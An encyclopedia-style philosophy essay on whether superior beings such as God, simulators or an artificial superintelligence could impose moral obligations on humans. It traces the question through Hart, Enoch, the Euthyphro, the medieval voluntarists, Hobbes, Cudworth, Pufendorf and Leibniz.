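# Whether superintelligent beings can generate moral obligations for humans

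## What it takes for one being to bind another

Moral philosophers ask whether a superior being, meaning any being whose abilities far exceed ours, can generate moral obligations for humans. Such a being could be God, an advanced alien, a simulator (a being that runs a computed world whose inhabitants have minds), or an artificial superintelligence (a machine mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task). A moral obligation is something a person must do, and someone who omits it without an excuse is to blame. That makes it stronger than a reason, since people often pass up things they have some reason to do without being blamed. Most of the literature concerns God and goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. There is much less work on simulators and artificial minds, and it is recent.

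Suppose a being can clearly end our world. It has moved the Moon a little and put it back, and nobody doubts that it could do worse. It orders everyone except small children and the sick to fast one day a week, and it gives no explanation. Such fasting is morally neutral. It does little harm or good, and before the order people had no duty to fast and no duty to eat. If they now have a duty to fast, it must come from the being. An order to stop torturing animals would be a worse test, because people already had reason to stop and it would be hard to tell what the order had added.

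### Being forced, having a reason, having an obligation

A superintelligent being that wanted people to fast on Wednesdays could make all food vanish on those days. People would go hungry, but they wouldn't have done anything, so no question of duty would arise. If the being instead threatened to end the world unless people fasted, they would have a choice and an excellent reason to fast.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a robbery to show that a threat doesn't create an obligation. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), a gunman threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his money. We would say that the man was obliged to pay, but it would be wrong to say that he had an obligation to pay. "He was obliged" mostly describes his psychology. He expected serious harm and paid to avoid it. (Hart adds that the harm can't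 be trivial and the threat has to be believable.) An obligation doesn't depend on any of this. A conscript has an obligation to report for service even if he has bribed the court and runs no risk, and even if he never shows up. Hart used this against theorists such as the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who had defined obligation by the chance of suffering for disobedience. That definition would wrongly make it a contradiction to say "he has an obligation but he'll certainly get away with it."

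In the fasting case, the conscript's counterpart is someone in a valley where the being cannot tell who is eating. If fear of the being is the only reason to fast, this person does nothing wrong by eating on a fast day. If eating would still be wrong, something other than the threat obliges them to fast.

A prudential reason, meaning a reason of self-interest, also differs from being obliged in Hart's sense, because someone can have such a reason without knowing it. A hermit who has never heard of the being still has reason to fast if eating would get him killed. Even when someone has a conclusive reason to act, an obligation adds something further, because it opens them to blame for not acting. David Owens writes in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that people who ignore a decisive reason may look foolish or irrational, but others won't blame them unless they were under an obligation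 to be more sensible.

Owens also distinguishes coercive orders from commands. A robber issues a coercive order, which is in effect a request backed by a threat, and he doesn't claim to be entitled to the money. Someone who issues a command does claim authority over her hearers. She communicates an intention to put them under an obligation by that very communication. If the being says only "fast, or I end the world", it is issuing a coercive order. If it tells people that they are duty-bound to fast because it has spoken, it claims a power to command, and the question is then whether it has that power.

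### Knowing better and being in charge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of authority that are easy to confuse when the being is very intelligent. A theoretical authority's judgement is a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis is. A practical authority's directives are reasons to act. On the strongest reading, a practical authority has a normative power to give other people duties by telling them to do things, much as a person who makes a promise gives herself a duty.

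A superior being that was honest as well as knowledgeable would be a theoretical authority on many subjects, but this does little to explain how its order to fast could create a duty. If fasting is morally neutral, there is no hidden truth about it for the being to know. If fasting isn't neutral and the being can see why, its order is good evidence of a duty, but the order isn't the source of that duty.

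Knowing better also doesn't give anyone authority over others. N. P. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, points out that it is often rational to defer to people who have no standing to demand deference. Passers-by who tell a smoker in the street to stop may well be right about the smoking, but the smoker is still entitled to question their standing to give orders. An employee can weigh a coworker's request to attend a meeting against her other work, but if her boss makes the same request, she has to go, at least as far as her job is concerned. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to base practical authority on something close to better judgement. On his service conception, authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. Some philosophers hold instead that practical authority makes no sense at all. If they are right, no being,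 however superior, could do more than inform people of their duties.

Whether the being has practical authority affects, among other things, who is responsible for the results of its commands. Owens holds that a binding command transfers responsibility from the person who obeys it to the person who gives it. When an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car, the angry owner should complain to the officer. This transfer has limits, since Owens doesn't think that obeying orders excuses an atrocity. So if the being's order to fast every week is binding, a baker ruined by the fast has a grievance against the being, not against the customers who obeyed. If the order isn't binding, and the customers weren't acting under duress, they are responsible for what they did.

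### "Because I told you to"

A binding command gives people a content-independent reason, which is a reason to do an act because someone commanded it, whatever the act is, within limits. In *In Defense of Content-Independence*, Adams tests for this by changing first the content of a command and then its source. If a parent tells a child to go to bed, the child has to obey, and would still have to if the parent said to eat the peas instead. But the child wouldn't have to go to bed if a stranger said to, so the duty depends on who gives the command.

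Someone who thinks the being has real authority should say that people would be equally bound if it had ordered silence on Tuesdays instead of the fast, but would not be bound if a neighbour had ordered the fast.

Threats are different because, on Adams's account, the penalty is part of a threat's content, so the reason to comply shrinks when the penalty does. A robber who threatens to kill his victim gives him a very strong reason to hand over the wallet, while one who threatens to poke him weakly in the arm gives him hardly any. If the being could do nothing worse than cause light drizzle, any remaining reason to fast could not come from the threat of destruction.

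The words "within limits" raise a difficulty, because an order to enslave people binds nobody, apparently because of its content. Adams replies that the content matters indirectly, as evidence about the source. If the United States legalised slavery again, its government would have shown such bad judgement that it would lose its authority, and its later laws would not bind either, at least until it had somehow recovered. Slightly unjust laws do bind, since an authority that people obey only when they agree with it is useless. By this reasoning, a being that ordered a massacre could not oblige people to fast two days later. Adams acknowledges that his solution suits theories like Raz's, which base authority on good judgement. If a being's authority rested on something else, such as having made the world, it is much less clear why one monstrous order should stop its harmless orders from binding.

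### Three ways to give someone a reason

None of this explains how the being's words could produce a reason. In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, David Enoch distinguishes three ways people give each other reasons, which he had worked out at more length in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011).

One way to give someone a reason is to point out a reason they already had. Enoch imagines that he is about to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him when a friend mentions how the scene will affect the atmosphere in the department. The friend informs him of a reason but doesn't create one. A superintelligent being would do the same if it announced that a weekly fast protects people against some approaching disease, since anyone with the same information could have told them.

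Another way to give someone a reason is to change the facts. When a grocer raises the price of milk, her customers gain a reason to buy less of it. But she has only triggered a general reason to save money, which had nothing to do with her, and she needn't have intended to do so.

Threats trigger reasons in the same way as the grocer's price, but the reasons can be much weightier. Enoch borrows an example in which the son of a brutal dictator "orders" someone to do something. The boy has no authority, even by his father's rules, but if the person refuses, the father will fly into a rage and brutalise innocent people. Enoch accepts that the person now has a reason, and even an obligation, to do what the boy says.

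A threat can therefore leave people with a genuine moral obligation. In the fasting case, if the being will destroy the world unless people fast, then skipping the fast endangers everyone else, and people may well have a duty not to skip it. This is the existing duty not to get others killed, and the being has only created circumstances in which it requires fasting. Enoch notes that a threat and a warning about the same danger give equally good reasons. If astronomers found that a mindless mechanism would destroy the Earth unless everyone fasted weekly, people would have the same duty to fast, even though no one had commanded it.

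A being with authority would need the remaining way of giving reasons, which Enoch calls robust reason-giving. He asks a friend to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest her, and she now has a reason to read it, apparently just because he asked. In such cases, the speaker intends to give the hearer a reason, communicates that intention, and means the reason to depend on the hearer's recognising that intention. If the friend reads the draft only to keep the head of department happy, she has done what he asked, but the request hasn't worked as he intended. A robber's threat, by contrast, works as intended even when the victim pays purely out of fear.

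Even before Enoch asked, it was true that his friend would have a reason to read the draft if he asked. Perhaps she already had a standing reason to read it if asked. His request then triggers that reason much as the price of milk does, and robust reason-giving is a special kind of triggering, distinguished by the speaker's intentions. The alternative, which Enoch takes from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, is that having the reason simply consists in being asked. Enoch can't believe this about his own requests, but he finds it less far-fetched about God, who has a unique place in the universe. A divine command theorist (someone who holds that obligations depend on God's commands) can say that being under an obligation just is being commanded by God, with no earlier duty to obey. This account probably wouldn't work for a simulator, because there could be many simulators, and ours might itself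 be living in someone else's simulation.

Enoch knows of no other explanation, so he settles on triggering, at least for requests and the law. Some philosophers disagree and think that requests and commands create reasons directly. If Enoch is right, and the being isn't the kind whose commands could be what obligation consists in, the fasting case depends on whether humans already had a reason, before the being spoke, to do what such a being tells them. The dictator's son fails even if he has all the right intentions, because nobody has a standing reason to do as he says. Enoch mostly discusses reasons and leaves obligations aside. For the being to impose a duty to fast, humans would probably need a standing duty to obey it, not just a standing reason.

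### Duties to a being that has asked for nothing

People might also have duties to the being that it never imposed. They may owe it thanks if it once deflected a comet headed for Earth, and some care not to hurt it if it can suffer. These duties rest on what the being has done or what it is, so people would have them even if it were silent or unaware of humans.

Having a claim on people is separate from being able to command them. Owens notes that a legitimate authority may be able to issue binding commands without having a right to be obeyed, and Adams also denies that deference to an authority must be owed to that authority. A driver who ignores a traffic officer may wrong other people on the road without wronging the officer. A woman who pulls a stranger out of a river has earned his gratitude, but that doesn't give her the authority to tell him when to eat. Gratitude may still connect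 having a claim with being able to command. If it includes a duty to do some of what a benefactor asks, an order to fast could trigger that standing duty, and some of the old arguments for obeying God take this form.

What people might owe a superintelligent being depends on what sort of being it is. God, as traditional theism describes him, is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and he made everything. A simulator would have made us and would have nearly total power over our world, but it might be weak and mortal in its own. It could look up any fact about us but might not do so, and it need not be good. An artificial superintelligence would know far more than we do but still make mistakes, and its power would be limited by the same physics as ours. Humans would have made it, and whether it was good would depend on how it turned out. So an argument from creation that works for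 God may also work for a simulator, but it can't give a machine we built authority over us. An argument from perfect goodness doesn't apply to the simulator or the machine without evidence about their characters.

Philosophers have looked for the source of such obligations in a superior being's will, power, excellence, goodness, interests, and knowledge, in its having created or benefited us, and in the norms it shares with other agents.

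## Plato to Suárez: does a god's will make an act obligatory?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, written around 380 BC, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. The father had tied up a servant who had killed someone and sent for advice on what to do, but the servant died in his bonds before the advice came. Euthyphro is sure that the prosecution is pious, so Socrates asks him what piety is. Euthyphro answers that the pious (some translators write "the holy") is whatever is dear to the gods.

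Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, and that they must quarrel about right and wrong, since they could settle a dispute about numbers or weights by counting or weighing. One god loves what another hates, so the same act would be both pious and impious. Euthyphro revises his definition to say that the pious is what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them.

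His argument takes up about a page, 10a to 11b in the standard numbering. In the Loeb translation on Perseus, it has these steps:

1. If someone carries a thing, it is a carried thing because someone carries it. Nobody carries it because it is a carried thing. The same goes for leading and seeing.
2. The same goes for loving. A thing is god-loved because the gods love it, and they don't love it because it is god-loved.
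3. The gods love pious things because those things are pious. Euthyphro accepts this.
4. So pious things are not pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro accepts this too.
5. Suppose that being pious and being god-loved were the same thing. Then we could swap one for the other. Step 3 would become "the gods love god-loved things because they are god-loved", which contradicts step 2. Step 2 would become "pious things are pious because the gods love them", which contradicts step 4.
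6. So being pious and being god-loved are different things.

Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to pious things, namely that the gods love them, but hasn't said what piety is.

The move from step 3 to step 4 relies on the fact that explanations can't run in a circle. If a film is a prizewinner because the jury voted for it, then its being a prizewinner can't be why they voted for it. They must have had some other reason, such as the acting, or no reason at all. This doesn't depend on which came first in time. Even if the gods had loved pious acts from all eternity, their love couldn't both make the acts pious and be a response to the acts' piety.

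The argument shows only that no one can consistently give both answers. The gods could still love every pious act and nothing else. The argument depends on step 3, which Socrates doesn't prove. Someone who thinks the gods' love makes acts pious should reject step 3, which avoids the contradiction.

### From piety to obligation

Plato's question about piety and love is closer than it looks to the later debate about obligation and commands. A translator's note to Plato's *Euthyphro* explains that the Greek word *hosion* meant something like "required by religion" or "permitted by religion", but was also used as a general term of praise with its own ethical content. The note compares it to the English word "sin", which people with no religious views also understand.

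In *Divine Command Theory without a Divine Commander*, Bass asks the modern version of the question: does God command acts because they are right, or are they right because he commands them? Replacing love with commands makes the second answer more attractive. Love is usually a response to something in its object, but a command from someone with authority does seem able to create a duty, as the order to fast would if the being had authority. The difficulty is in claiming that *every* obligation arises this way, including the obligation not to torture people.

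The view that acts are right only because God wills them is the ambitious form of theological voluntarism, the family of views on which moral statuses depend on acts of God's will. On this view, God could have willed other acts, such as Bass's examples of deliberate cruelty and avoiding the cracks in the pavement, and those would have been right instead. God might also have said nothing about torturing babies, in which case it wouldn't be wrong. Some arbitrariness is harmless, as when a being chooses Wednesday rather than Thursday for a fast and either day is good enough, but a being whose choice is completely unrestricted could choose cruelty.

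Praise also becomes empty. Believers call God just and mean it as a compliment. If justice is whatever God wills, the compliment only means that God does what he wills, and a tyrant in his position would deserve it equally. (Leibniz later pressed this kind of objection against the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, and modern divine command theorists reply by explaining God's goodness in some way that doesn't depend on his commands.)

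On the other answer, God commands acts because they are right. His commands are excellent evidence about our duties, but we would have had the same duties if he had kept silent. Many theologians have found this hard to accept, for reasons that apply only to God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) reports the argument that God is all-powerful and free but cannot do wrong, so any moral requirements he hadn't made would limit his power and freedom. That argument gives us no reason to favour voluntarism about a simulator or an artificial superintelligence, because nobody thinks their power or freedom has to be unlimited.

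The Euthyphro dilemma applies in full to superintelligent beings. Socrates's argument uses no fact about the gods except that they love things, and the modern version needs only a being that wills or commands. Greater knowledge would make such a being better at finding out what is right, if there is something to find out, and greater power would make it better at enforcing its wishes. Neither settles whether acts are right because the being wills them or whether it wills them because they are right. Bass imagines a creator called Clod, who is all-powerful and all-knowing but whose character is cruel, malicious or arbitrary. If will alone makes acts right, Clod's will does so too. Anyone who thinks that God's will binds us but Clod's doesn't has to explain the difference by something other than will.

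The problem of quarrelling gods, which monotheists don't face, also arises for artificial superintelligences. Two of them might want opposite things from us, and if the will of either were enough to create an obligation, we would be obliged both to do something and not to do it.

### Scotus on what God could change

Stories in the Bible gave medieval theologians reason to ask how much of morality God could alter. God tells Abraham to kill his son, lets the Israelites carry off the Egyptians' valuables, and tells the prophet Hosea to marry a prostitute. These look like dispensations, in which a lawgiver releases someone from a law in a particular case. But if the Ten Commandments belong to the natural law, and the natural law can't change, God shouldn't have been able to grant dispensations from them.

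The Franciscan John Duns Scotus (died 1308) answered that most of the commandments don't belong to the natural law in the strict sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* explains, he reserved that status for moral statements that are self-evidently true because of the meanings of their terms, and for whatever follows from them. God can't make these false. They come from the first table of the commandments, which covers duties to God, but Scotus didn't think it self-evident that people should worship on Saturday, or even that they should worship God at some time or other. He included only the prohibitions on hating God, worshipping other gods and treating God with irreverence.

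The second table covers duties to other people, such as the duties not to kill or steal. Scotus held that these rules are "highly consonant" with the necessary ones but don't follow from them. The rule against theft presupposes private property, which Scotus thought wasn't essential to human beings (Moral Apologetics, *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 4*). He also says that I can want my neighbour to love God without wanting him to stay alive (Allan Wolter's translation, quoted in the blog post *Duns Scotus*, 2011). So even a duty to want others to love God wouldn't entail a duty not to kill them.

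Scotus thought that the second table is up to God because it is contingent. We have a duty to honour our parents but not our cousins, and God could have imposed both duties or neither. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, God may have had some reasons for his choice, but nothing fully explains it except that he made it, just as nothing but his choice fully explains why there are elephants and no unicorns.

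Borland and Hillman, in *Scotus and God's Arbitrary Will*, reject the view that these rules are largely arbitrary. They argue that other interpreters conflate the claim that the second-table laws are contingent with the claim that they are not universal. They also stress that Scotus still counted these laws as natural laws, in harmony with the necessary ones, and not as rules that hold merely because God laid them down. If they are right, God had considerable grounds for his choice, even though he could have chosen differently.

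Very little of this applies to other superior beings. Scotus thinks that nobody may hate God because God is by definition the being most worthy of love. A simulator is not, so his argument doesn't show that hating one is wrong. His case for the second table depends on the claim that every contingent truth is up to God. A simulator may decide whether our world contains elephants, but we would need a further argument to show that it also decides what we owe our parents.

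### Ockham and the command to hate God

William of Ockham (died 1347), also a Franciscan, is famous for going further. Three centuries later, the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez attributed to him the claims that no act is bad unless God prohibits it, and that any bad act could become good if God prescribed it (*De Legibus*, book 2, chap. 6). The second claim removes Scotus's exception, because it implies that hating God would be good if God ordered it. Ockham did draw this conclusion in his commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of the time, where he put hatred of God alongside theft and adultery.

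Suárez thought the example of hating God refuted voluntarism. If hating God weren't bad in itself, God could choose not to prohibit it, and it could then be permissible or even righteous, which Suárez calls plainly absurd. A committed voluntarist can deny that this is absurd, so the example mostly shows how counterintuitive a conclusion the voluntarist has to accept.

Ockham himself noticed a different problem in his *Quodlibetal Questions*. Suppose God orders a woman not to love him. If she obeys because she loves God above everything, she is loving him and therefore disobeying. Ockham concluded that her will couldn't perform this act of obedience. This limits what she can do, but it doesn't show that God couldn't give the order.

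Scholars disagree about how far Ockham was a voluntarist. Kwasniewski (2004) points to Marilyn McCord Adams's 1987 essay "Ockham: Voluntarist or Naturalist?" and a short book by Harry Klocker that interprets Ockham largely favourably. Part of the difficulty is that Ockham also taught that a fully virtuous person acts as right reason dictates, which is hard to square with the view that goodness depends only on what God has ordered. One way to reconcile the texts is to suppose that right reason itself tells people to love God and therefore to obey him. In that case, God's commands trigger the duty to obey, but the duty itself comes from reason.

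### Suárez's middle view

The fourteenth-century theologian Gregory of Rimini disagreed with Ockham. He held that natural law only indicates what is good and bad. Even if God didn't exist, or judged wrongly, Gregory said, lying would still violate natural law as long as human reason condemned it. Suárez wanted to avoid both Ockham's answer and Gregory's.

Suárez objected that pointing out that an act is bad doesn't create a law against it, because a law needs a superior who wills to bind others. A teacher who explains that lying is bad hasn't forbidden it, and someone with no power over us could make the same judgement. God also judges that lying is bad, so Gregory's view would make God subject to a natural law of his own, which Suárez thought was a mistake.

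But God's will can't fully explain why acts are bad either. Theologians commonly said that God forbids certain acts *because* they are bad. If so, the prohibition can't be what first makes them bad, since an effect can't be the reason for its own cause. Socrates reasoned the same way about the direction of explanation. Suárez concluded that lying is bad because it conflicts with rational nature, that God forbids it for that reason, and that the prohibition then adds a further obligation. He saw nothing strange in having two obligations to do the same thing, as when someone vows to do what the law already requires.

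Suárez held that if God didn't forbid lying, it would still be bad, and even a sin and a fault, because people can be blamed for free acts that go against reason. It would lack only the special badness of an offence against God. If people could be blamed for lying anyway, they were already obliged not to lie, and God's command only adds a second reason to blame them. But Suárez often writes as though real obligation needs the will of a superior, and commentators disagree about whether he thought obligation depends on God's will.

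Suárez also denied that God could have left evil unforbidden. He thought God was free not to create rational beings, but once God had decided to create them, he had to govern them wisely and justly, much as someone who is free not to make a promise isn't free to break it afterwards. This argument depends entirely on God's goodness. It gives us no reason to think that a simulator would have forbidden us anything, since a simulator might start up our world to study the weather and never consider how its inhabitants ought to live.

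Suárez raised the objection that wrongdoing displeases God, but it also displeases any just person, including the saints in heaven, and their displeasure doesn't bind anyone. He replied that God is displeased as "supreme ruler" and not as a private person. God's power to oblige us then depends on his being our ruler, which takes more than good judgement and a good will. A superintelligence that hated cruelty as much as any saint would still be a private person in Suárez's sense, unless something else made it our ruler.

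## Hobbes to Burlamaqui: power, excellence and the right to command

Suárez's last reply assumed that God is our ruler. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to explain why. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), he bases God's right to rule on "irresistible power" alone, not on God's having created us or on our owing obedience in gratitude for benefits. If Hobbes is correct, a simulator or a machine that nobody could resist would have the same right.

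### Hobbes on irresistible power

Hobbes begins with people living without any government, in what he calls the condition of mere nature. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. In that condition everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. Nobody can enforce this right, because people are too nearly equal. (Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help, as Hobbes says in chapter 13.)
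3. So, for their own safety, people agree to give up the right and set up a sovereign.
4. Someone with irresistible power could protect himself and everyone else without any agreement, so he would have no reason to give the right up.
5. God has irresistible power, so he still has the right.

Hobbes argues that God has a right that everybody started with. God's power doesn't create this right but explains why he never had to give it up. Hobbes writes that he only needs to show "in what case it is never taken away".

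Hobbes finds support in the Book of Job. Job suffers terribly though he has done nothing to deserve it, and his friends infer that he must have sinned. God settles the argument by pointing to his own power, asking Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes takes this to vindicate Job and correct the friends. In his view, God may make innocent people suffer, as he does animals, which can't sin. Hobbes reserves the word "punishment" for suffering inflicted for sin, but he thinks God's right to inflict suffering doesn't depend on sin.

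Job's case is about whether God wrongs him. Hobbes says God does not, but this does not show whether Job would have had to obey an order.

The derivation has the same limit. In chapter 14 Hobbes defines a right as a liberty to do or not do something, and contrasts it with law, which binds. The right to everything is such a liberty. Before there is a government, I have a right to rule you, but you have no duty to obey me, since you have just as much right to rule me. If God has simply kept this right, he does nothing wrong by giving orders and hurting those who ignore them, but nobody has a duty to obey him. Hobbes even claims in chapter 21 that every obligation arises from some act of the person who has it. Most people have never agreed to obey God.

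Hobbes had tried to supply the missing duty in an earlier book, *De Cive* (1642). In chapter 15 he says people are obliged to obey God because they are weak. Someone who knows he can't resist, and who feels hope and fear, has to submit, and Hobbes counts this as a kind of natural obligation. He asks doubters to imagine two omnipotent beings. Neither would be bound to obey the other, so he concludes that we are bound to obey God because we aren't omnipotent.

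This conclusion doesn't follow, because the example suggests that a being has to be weaker than another to be bound by it, but not that being weaker is enough. Two omnipotent beings would differ from God and us in other ways, since neither would have made or looked after the other. Hope and fear oblige people only in the way Hart's gunman obliges his victim. They give people no reason to fast in the valley where the being can't see who is eating.

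Hobbes could make a better argument from his own laws of nature, which tell people to seek peace. Fighting an irresistible being is hopeless and would probably get other people killed, so these laws might require people to submit. But then the being has only triggered a duty that people already had, as the dictator's son did in Enoch's example.

Hobbes also has an unusual view of who God's subjects are. He says that, strictly speaking, a king rules only those he governs by words, promises and threats. Stones and animals aren't God's subjects because they can't understand his commands. Atheists aren't either, because they don't recognise any words as his, and Hobbes calls them God's enemies. On this view, if a superintelligent being broadcast an order to fast and some people took it for a hoax, the being could treat them as enemies, but they wouldn't be disobedient subjects.

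Laws also have to be made known clearly enough that nobody can plead ignorance. Hobbes thinks God has never done this for everyone by direct revelation, because God says different things to different people. God's laws for all of humanity are the ones natural reason can discover, such as equity, justice and mercy, along with rules about honouring God. Earlier in *Leviathan*, Hobbes defends the moral rules as what people need to live in peace. So even if power did give God the right to command, people would already have reason to do most of what he commands.

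### Cudworth: obedience must already be owed

Ralph Cudworth, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1688, attacked both Hobbes and the theologians who thought that God's will makes acts right or wrong. His *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality* did not appear until 1731.

Cudworth starts with the general claim that even God can't give a thing a property by will alone, without giving it what that property consists in. God can create or destroy a triangle, but he can't make something triangular without giving it three angles that add up to two right angles. In the same way, he can't make an act just without giving it whatever justice consists in. In scholastic terms, God's will is the efficient cause of things, which brings them into existence, but not their formal cause, which makes them what they are.

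A voluntarist could accept all this and reply that an obligation just consists in God's having commanded something. If so, God gives an act everything it needs to be obligatory by commanding it. Some commands clearly do seem to create obligations. If a legitimate ruler orders something that was morally indifferent, people acquire a duty to do it. Cudworth takes up this objection.

Cudworth answers that even here the ruler's will isn't what obliges people. Laws tell people to do things, or threaten them if they don't, but they don't tell people to be obliged. Suppose our superintelligent being tried to establish its authority by issuing the law "you must obey my laws". If people already had a duty to obey it, this law would be pointless. If they didn't, the law couldn't create one, because they would have no duty to obey this law either. He concludes that the duty to obey is "Older than all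 Laws". This is the first full statement of the prior obligation objection, that a command binds only people who already had a duty to obey the commander.

He explains what commands do by comparing them to promises. If I promise to do something morally indifferent, I now have to do it, but my words can't change what is right. Natural justice always required me to keep my promises, and this act is now something I have promised. Similarly, natural justice requires people to obey God and lawful governments. If they order a fast, fasting remains indifferent in itself, and the good of complying lies in the obedience. Enoch's account of triggering, more than three centuries later, has much the same structure.

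Cudworth adds two observations that are hard to explain if will alone creates duties. Only the will of someone with the right standing binds people, and even that person's orders don't bind when they go beyond certain limits. (He thinks that nature limits the power of command to indifferent things.)

Cudworth argues that the first law can't bind anyone, because nobody was already bound to obey the lawgiver. This argument works very well against a being that tries to decree its own authority. It works less well against the view, suggested by Schroeder's account of reasons, that being under an obligation just is being commanded by God, because anyone who holds this view denies that God's commands need an earlier duty. Modern divine command theorists reply along these lines. They still have to explain why God's commands create duties and a neighbour's don't, but the explanation could be a fact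 about God rather than a duty of ours.

Cudworth also discusses René Descartes's claim that even the truths of geometry depend on God's will. Some people found this attractive because they thought that otherwise something would be independent of God. Cudworth replies that these truths are independent only of God's will, and depend on his wisdom, which is just as much a part of him. It is better for a will to be guided by wisdom than to determine what counts as wise. This reason for accepting Descartes's claim does not carry over to a simulator, because nobody worries that some truths might be independent of a simulator.

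Cudworth says very little about what gives someone the standing to command. He assumes that God and lawful governments have it, so we can't tell from his argument whether a superintelligent being could.

### Pufendorf's just grounds

In *On the Duty of Man and Citizen* (1673), the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf defines a law as a decree by which a superior obliges a subject. Like Hobbes, he thinks that obligations come from superiors, but he doesn't think strength alone makes someone a superior. A superior must be able to hurt people who disobey, and must also have just grounds for expecting them to limit their freedom as he sees fit.

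He argued for this at greater length the year before, in book I, chapter 6 of *Of the Law of Nature and Nations*. In the words of the English translation's section titles, the power to impose obligations comes "Not from bare Strength", "Nor from Excellency of Nature only". Against Hobbes, he argues that someone who has only strength can make me do what he wants while I'm afraid of him, but once I stop being afraid, I have no reason to put his will before mine. Pufendorf still thinks strength matters, because people can safely ignore a ruler who has just grounds for commanding but no means of enforcement.

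People who based authority on excellence argued that a superior nature makes a being independent of inferior ones, which exist for its sake. Their examples were the soul, which governs the body because it is nobler, and humans, who rule animals. Pufendorf presents this argument in order to reject it, although later writers cite his chapter for it, which can make it look like his own. In the same section he describes people as having "a Power of being their own Governours and Directors". This undermines the comparison with the body, which has no judgement of its own for the soul to override. If we can already govern ourselves, a being's greater excellence doesn't by itself give us a reason to let it govern us.

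Pufendorf also considers the Epicurean gods, who are perfectly happy and take no interest in human affairs. He calls this picture of the gods senseless and impious, but he agrees with the Epicureans that if the gods were like that, there would be no point in religion or in fearing them.

Pufendorf's just grounds for commanding someone include having done him a great deal of good, and his voluntary submission. Another is wishing him well and being better able to look after him than he is himself, while also claiming the right to direct him. A superintelligence that had cured most diseases, cared about us and knew how to run our lives might claim several of these grounds.

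But Pufendorf doesn't let wise and kind people rule other adults on these grounds. As *Pufendorf's Solution to the Puzzle of Consent and Natural Law* (2020) explains, he thinks that people are naturally free and equal, and that authority over them requires their consent or an act by which they forfeit their freedom. Parents are a partial exception, because their authority comes partly from their duty to care for their children and partly from the consent the children would give if they could reason like adults. A superintelligent being might argue that it stands to us as parents do to children, and that we would agree to obey it if we were as intelligent as it is. The obvious reply is that adults, unlike small children, can run their own lives, even if something else could run them better.

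Pufendorf doesn't require consent to be explicit. He holds that a foreigner who enters a country tacitly accepts its laws while he is there. He also presumes that people born in a state have submitted to it, because its founders wanted their descendants to enjoy its benefits. A simulator would have trouble claiming tacit consent from everyone who lives in its world, because they, unlike the foreigner, could not have stayed away, and no founding generation of humans made an agreement with the simulator.

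Pufendorf offers another route, though. He thinks people have a natural duty to set up governments because they can't otherwise live together safely, and that consent settles who governs and how. If a superintelligent being could keep the peace and no human government could, people might have a duty to consent to its rule. Showing that no human government could keep the peace would take a lot of evidence, and the being still wouldn't have authority over people until they consented.

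### Leibniz and Barbeyrac

In 1706 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote a short critique of Pufendorf's textbook. Jean Barbeyrac, a Huguenot jurist who had translated Pufendorf into French, later published the critique with replies, and both are in the English edition of the textbook, *The Whole Duty of Man According to the Law of Nature*. Leibniz thought Pufendorf had misunderstood the purpose, subject matter and source of natural law.

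Leibniz objects that Pufendorf's account of the source of duty is circular. Pufendorf says that duties come from law, that law comes from a superior, and that nobody is a superior without just grounds. Leibniz asks where the justice of these grounds comes from. If it comes from a law, a superior must already have existed to make that law, and this superior must have had just grounds too. If it doesn't, then some things are just without anyone having decreed them, and Pufendorf was wrong about the source of justice.

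Cudworth had argued that subjects must already have a duty to obey. Leibniz starts instead with the ruler's claim to be entitled to obedience, so his objection applies to Pufendorf even if commands can create duties out of nothing. He also points out that if every duty comes from a superior, beings without a superior have no duties. God would then have none, though Leibniz considers him just by standards as fixed as those of arithmetic. A superintelligence at the top of the hierarchy would also have none, so it could place obligations on us without having any to us.

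Barbeyrac also responds to Leibniz's criticism of Pufendorf for confining natural law to this life. Leibniz objected that if there were no afterlife, it would be folly to give up one's property or life for others, and someone could even live comfortably by ruining other people. Barbeyrac answers that Leibniz has confused why we are obliged to do something with what would best motivate us to do it. Rewards and punishments after death are an excellent motive, but people ought to refrain from ruining each other whether or not they expect to be punished.

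Barbeyrac then accuses Leibniz of contradicting himself. Leibniz says elsewhere in the critique that there would be natural obligations even if God didn't exist. In that case, Barbeyrac says, we have all our duties except those to God with or without an afterlife. This is a fair objection to what Leibniz says about the afterlife, but it doesn't remove the circularity.

Barbeyrac's more important reply is that the nature of things can't oblige anyone by itself. Our reason may show us that some acts are fitting and others aren't, he argues, but our reason is only ourselves, and nobody can impose a binding obligation on himself, since he could release himself whenever he liked. (Pufendorf also denies that people can be obliged to themselves.) So someone else's will must bind us. But I can't release myself from the truths of arithmetic by changing my mind, even though I know them through my own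 reason. If moral truths are like that, as Leibniz thought, then we discover our obligations by reason and can't cancel them.

That leaves the question of where a superior's just grounds come from. Barbeyrac's own answer is in a note to Pufendorf's larger work, which the Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui quotes. All obligation, he says, goes back to our dependence on God, who gave us our existence and our faculties and may therefore decide how we use them. If a sculptor could make living statues, he would be entitled to their obedience just because he had made them. (Locke also appealed to God's workmanship.)

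This would stop the circle, because God is our creator regardless of any decree about what is just. But anyone who argues this way concedes a good deal to Leibniz, because a creator's entitlement to obedience is itself a moral truth that no superior made true by issuing a law.

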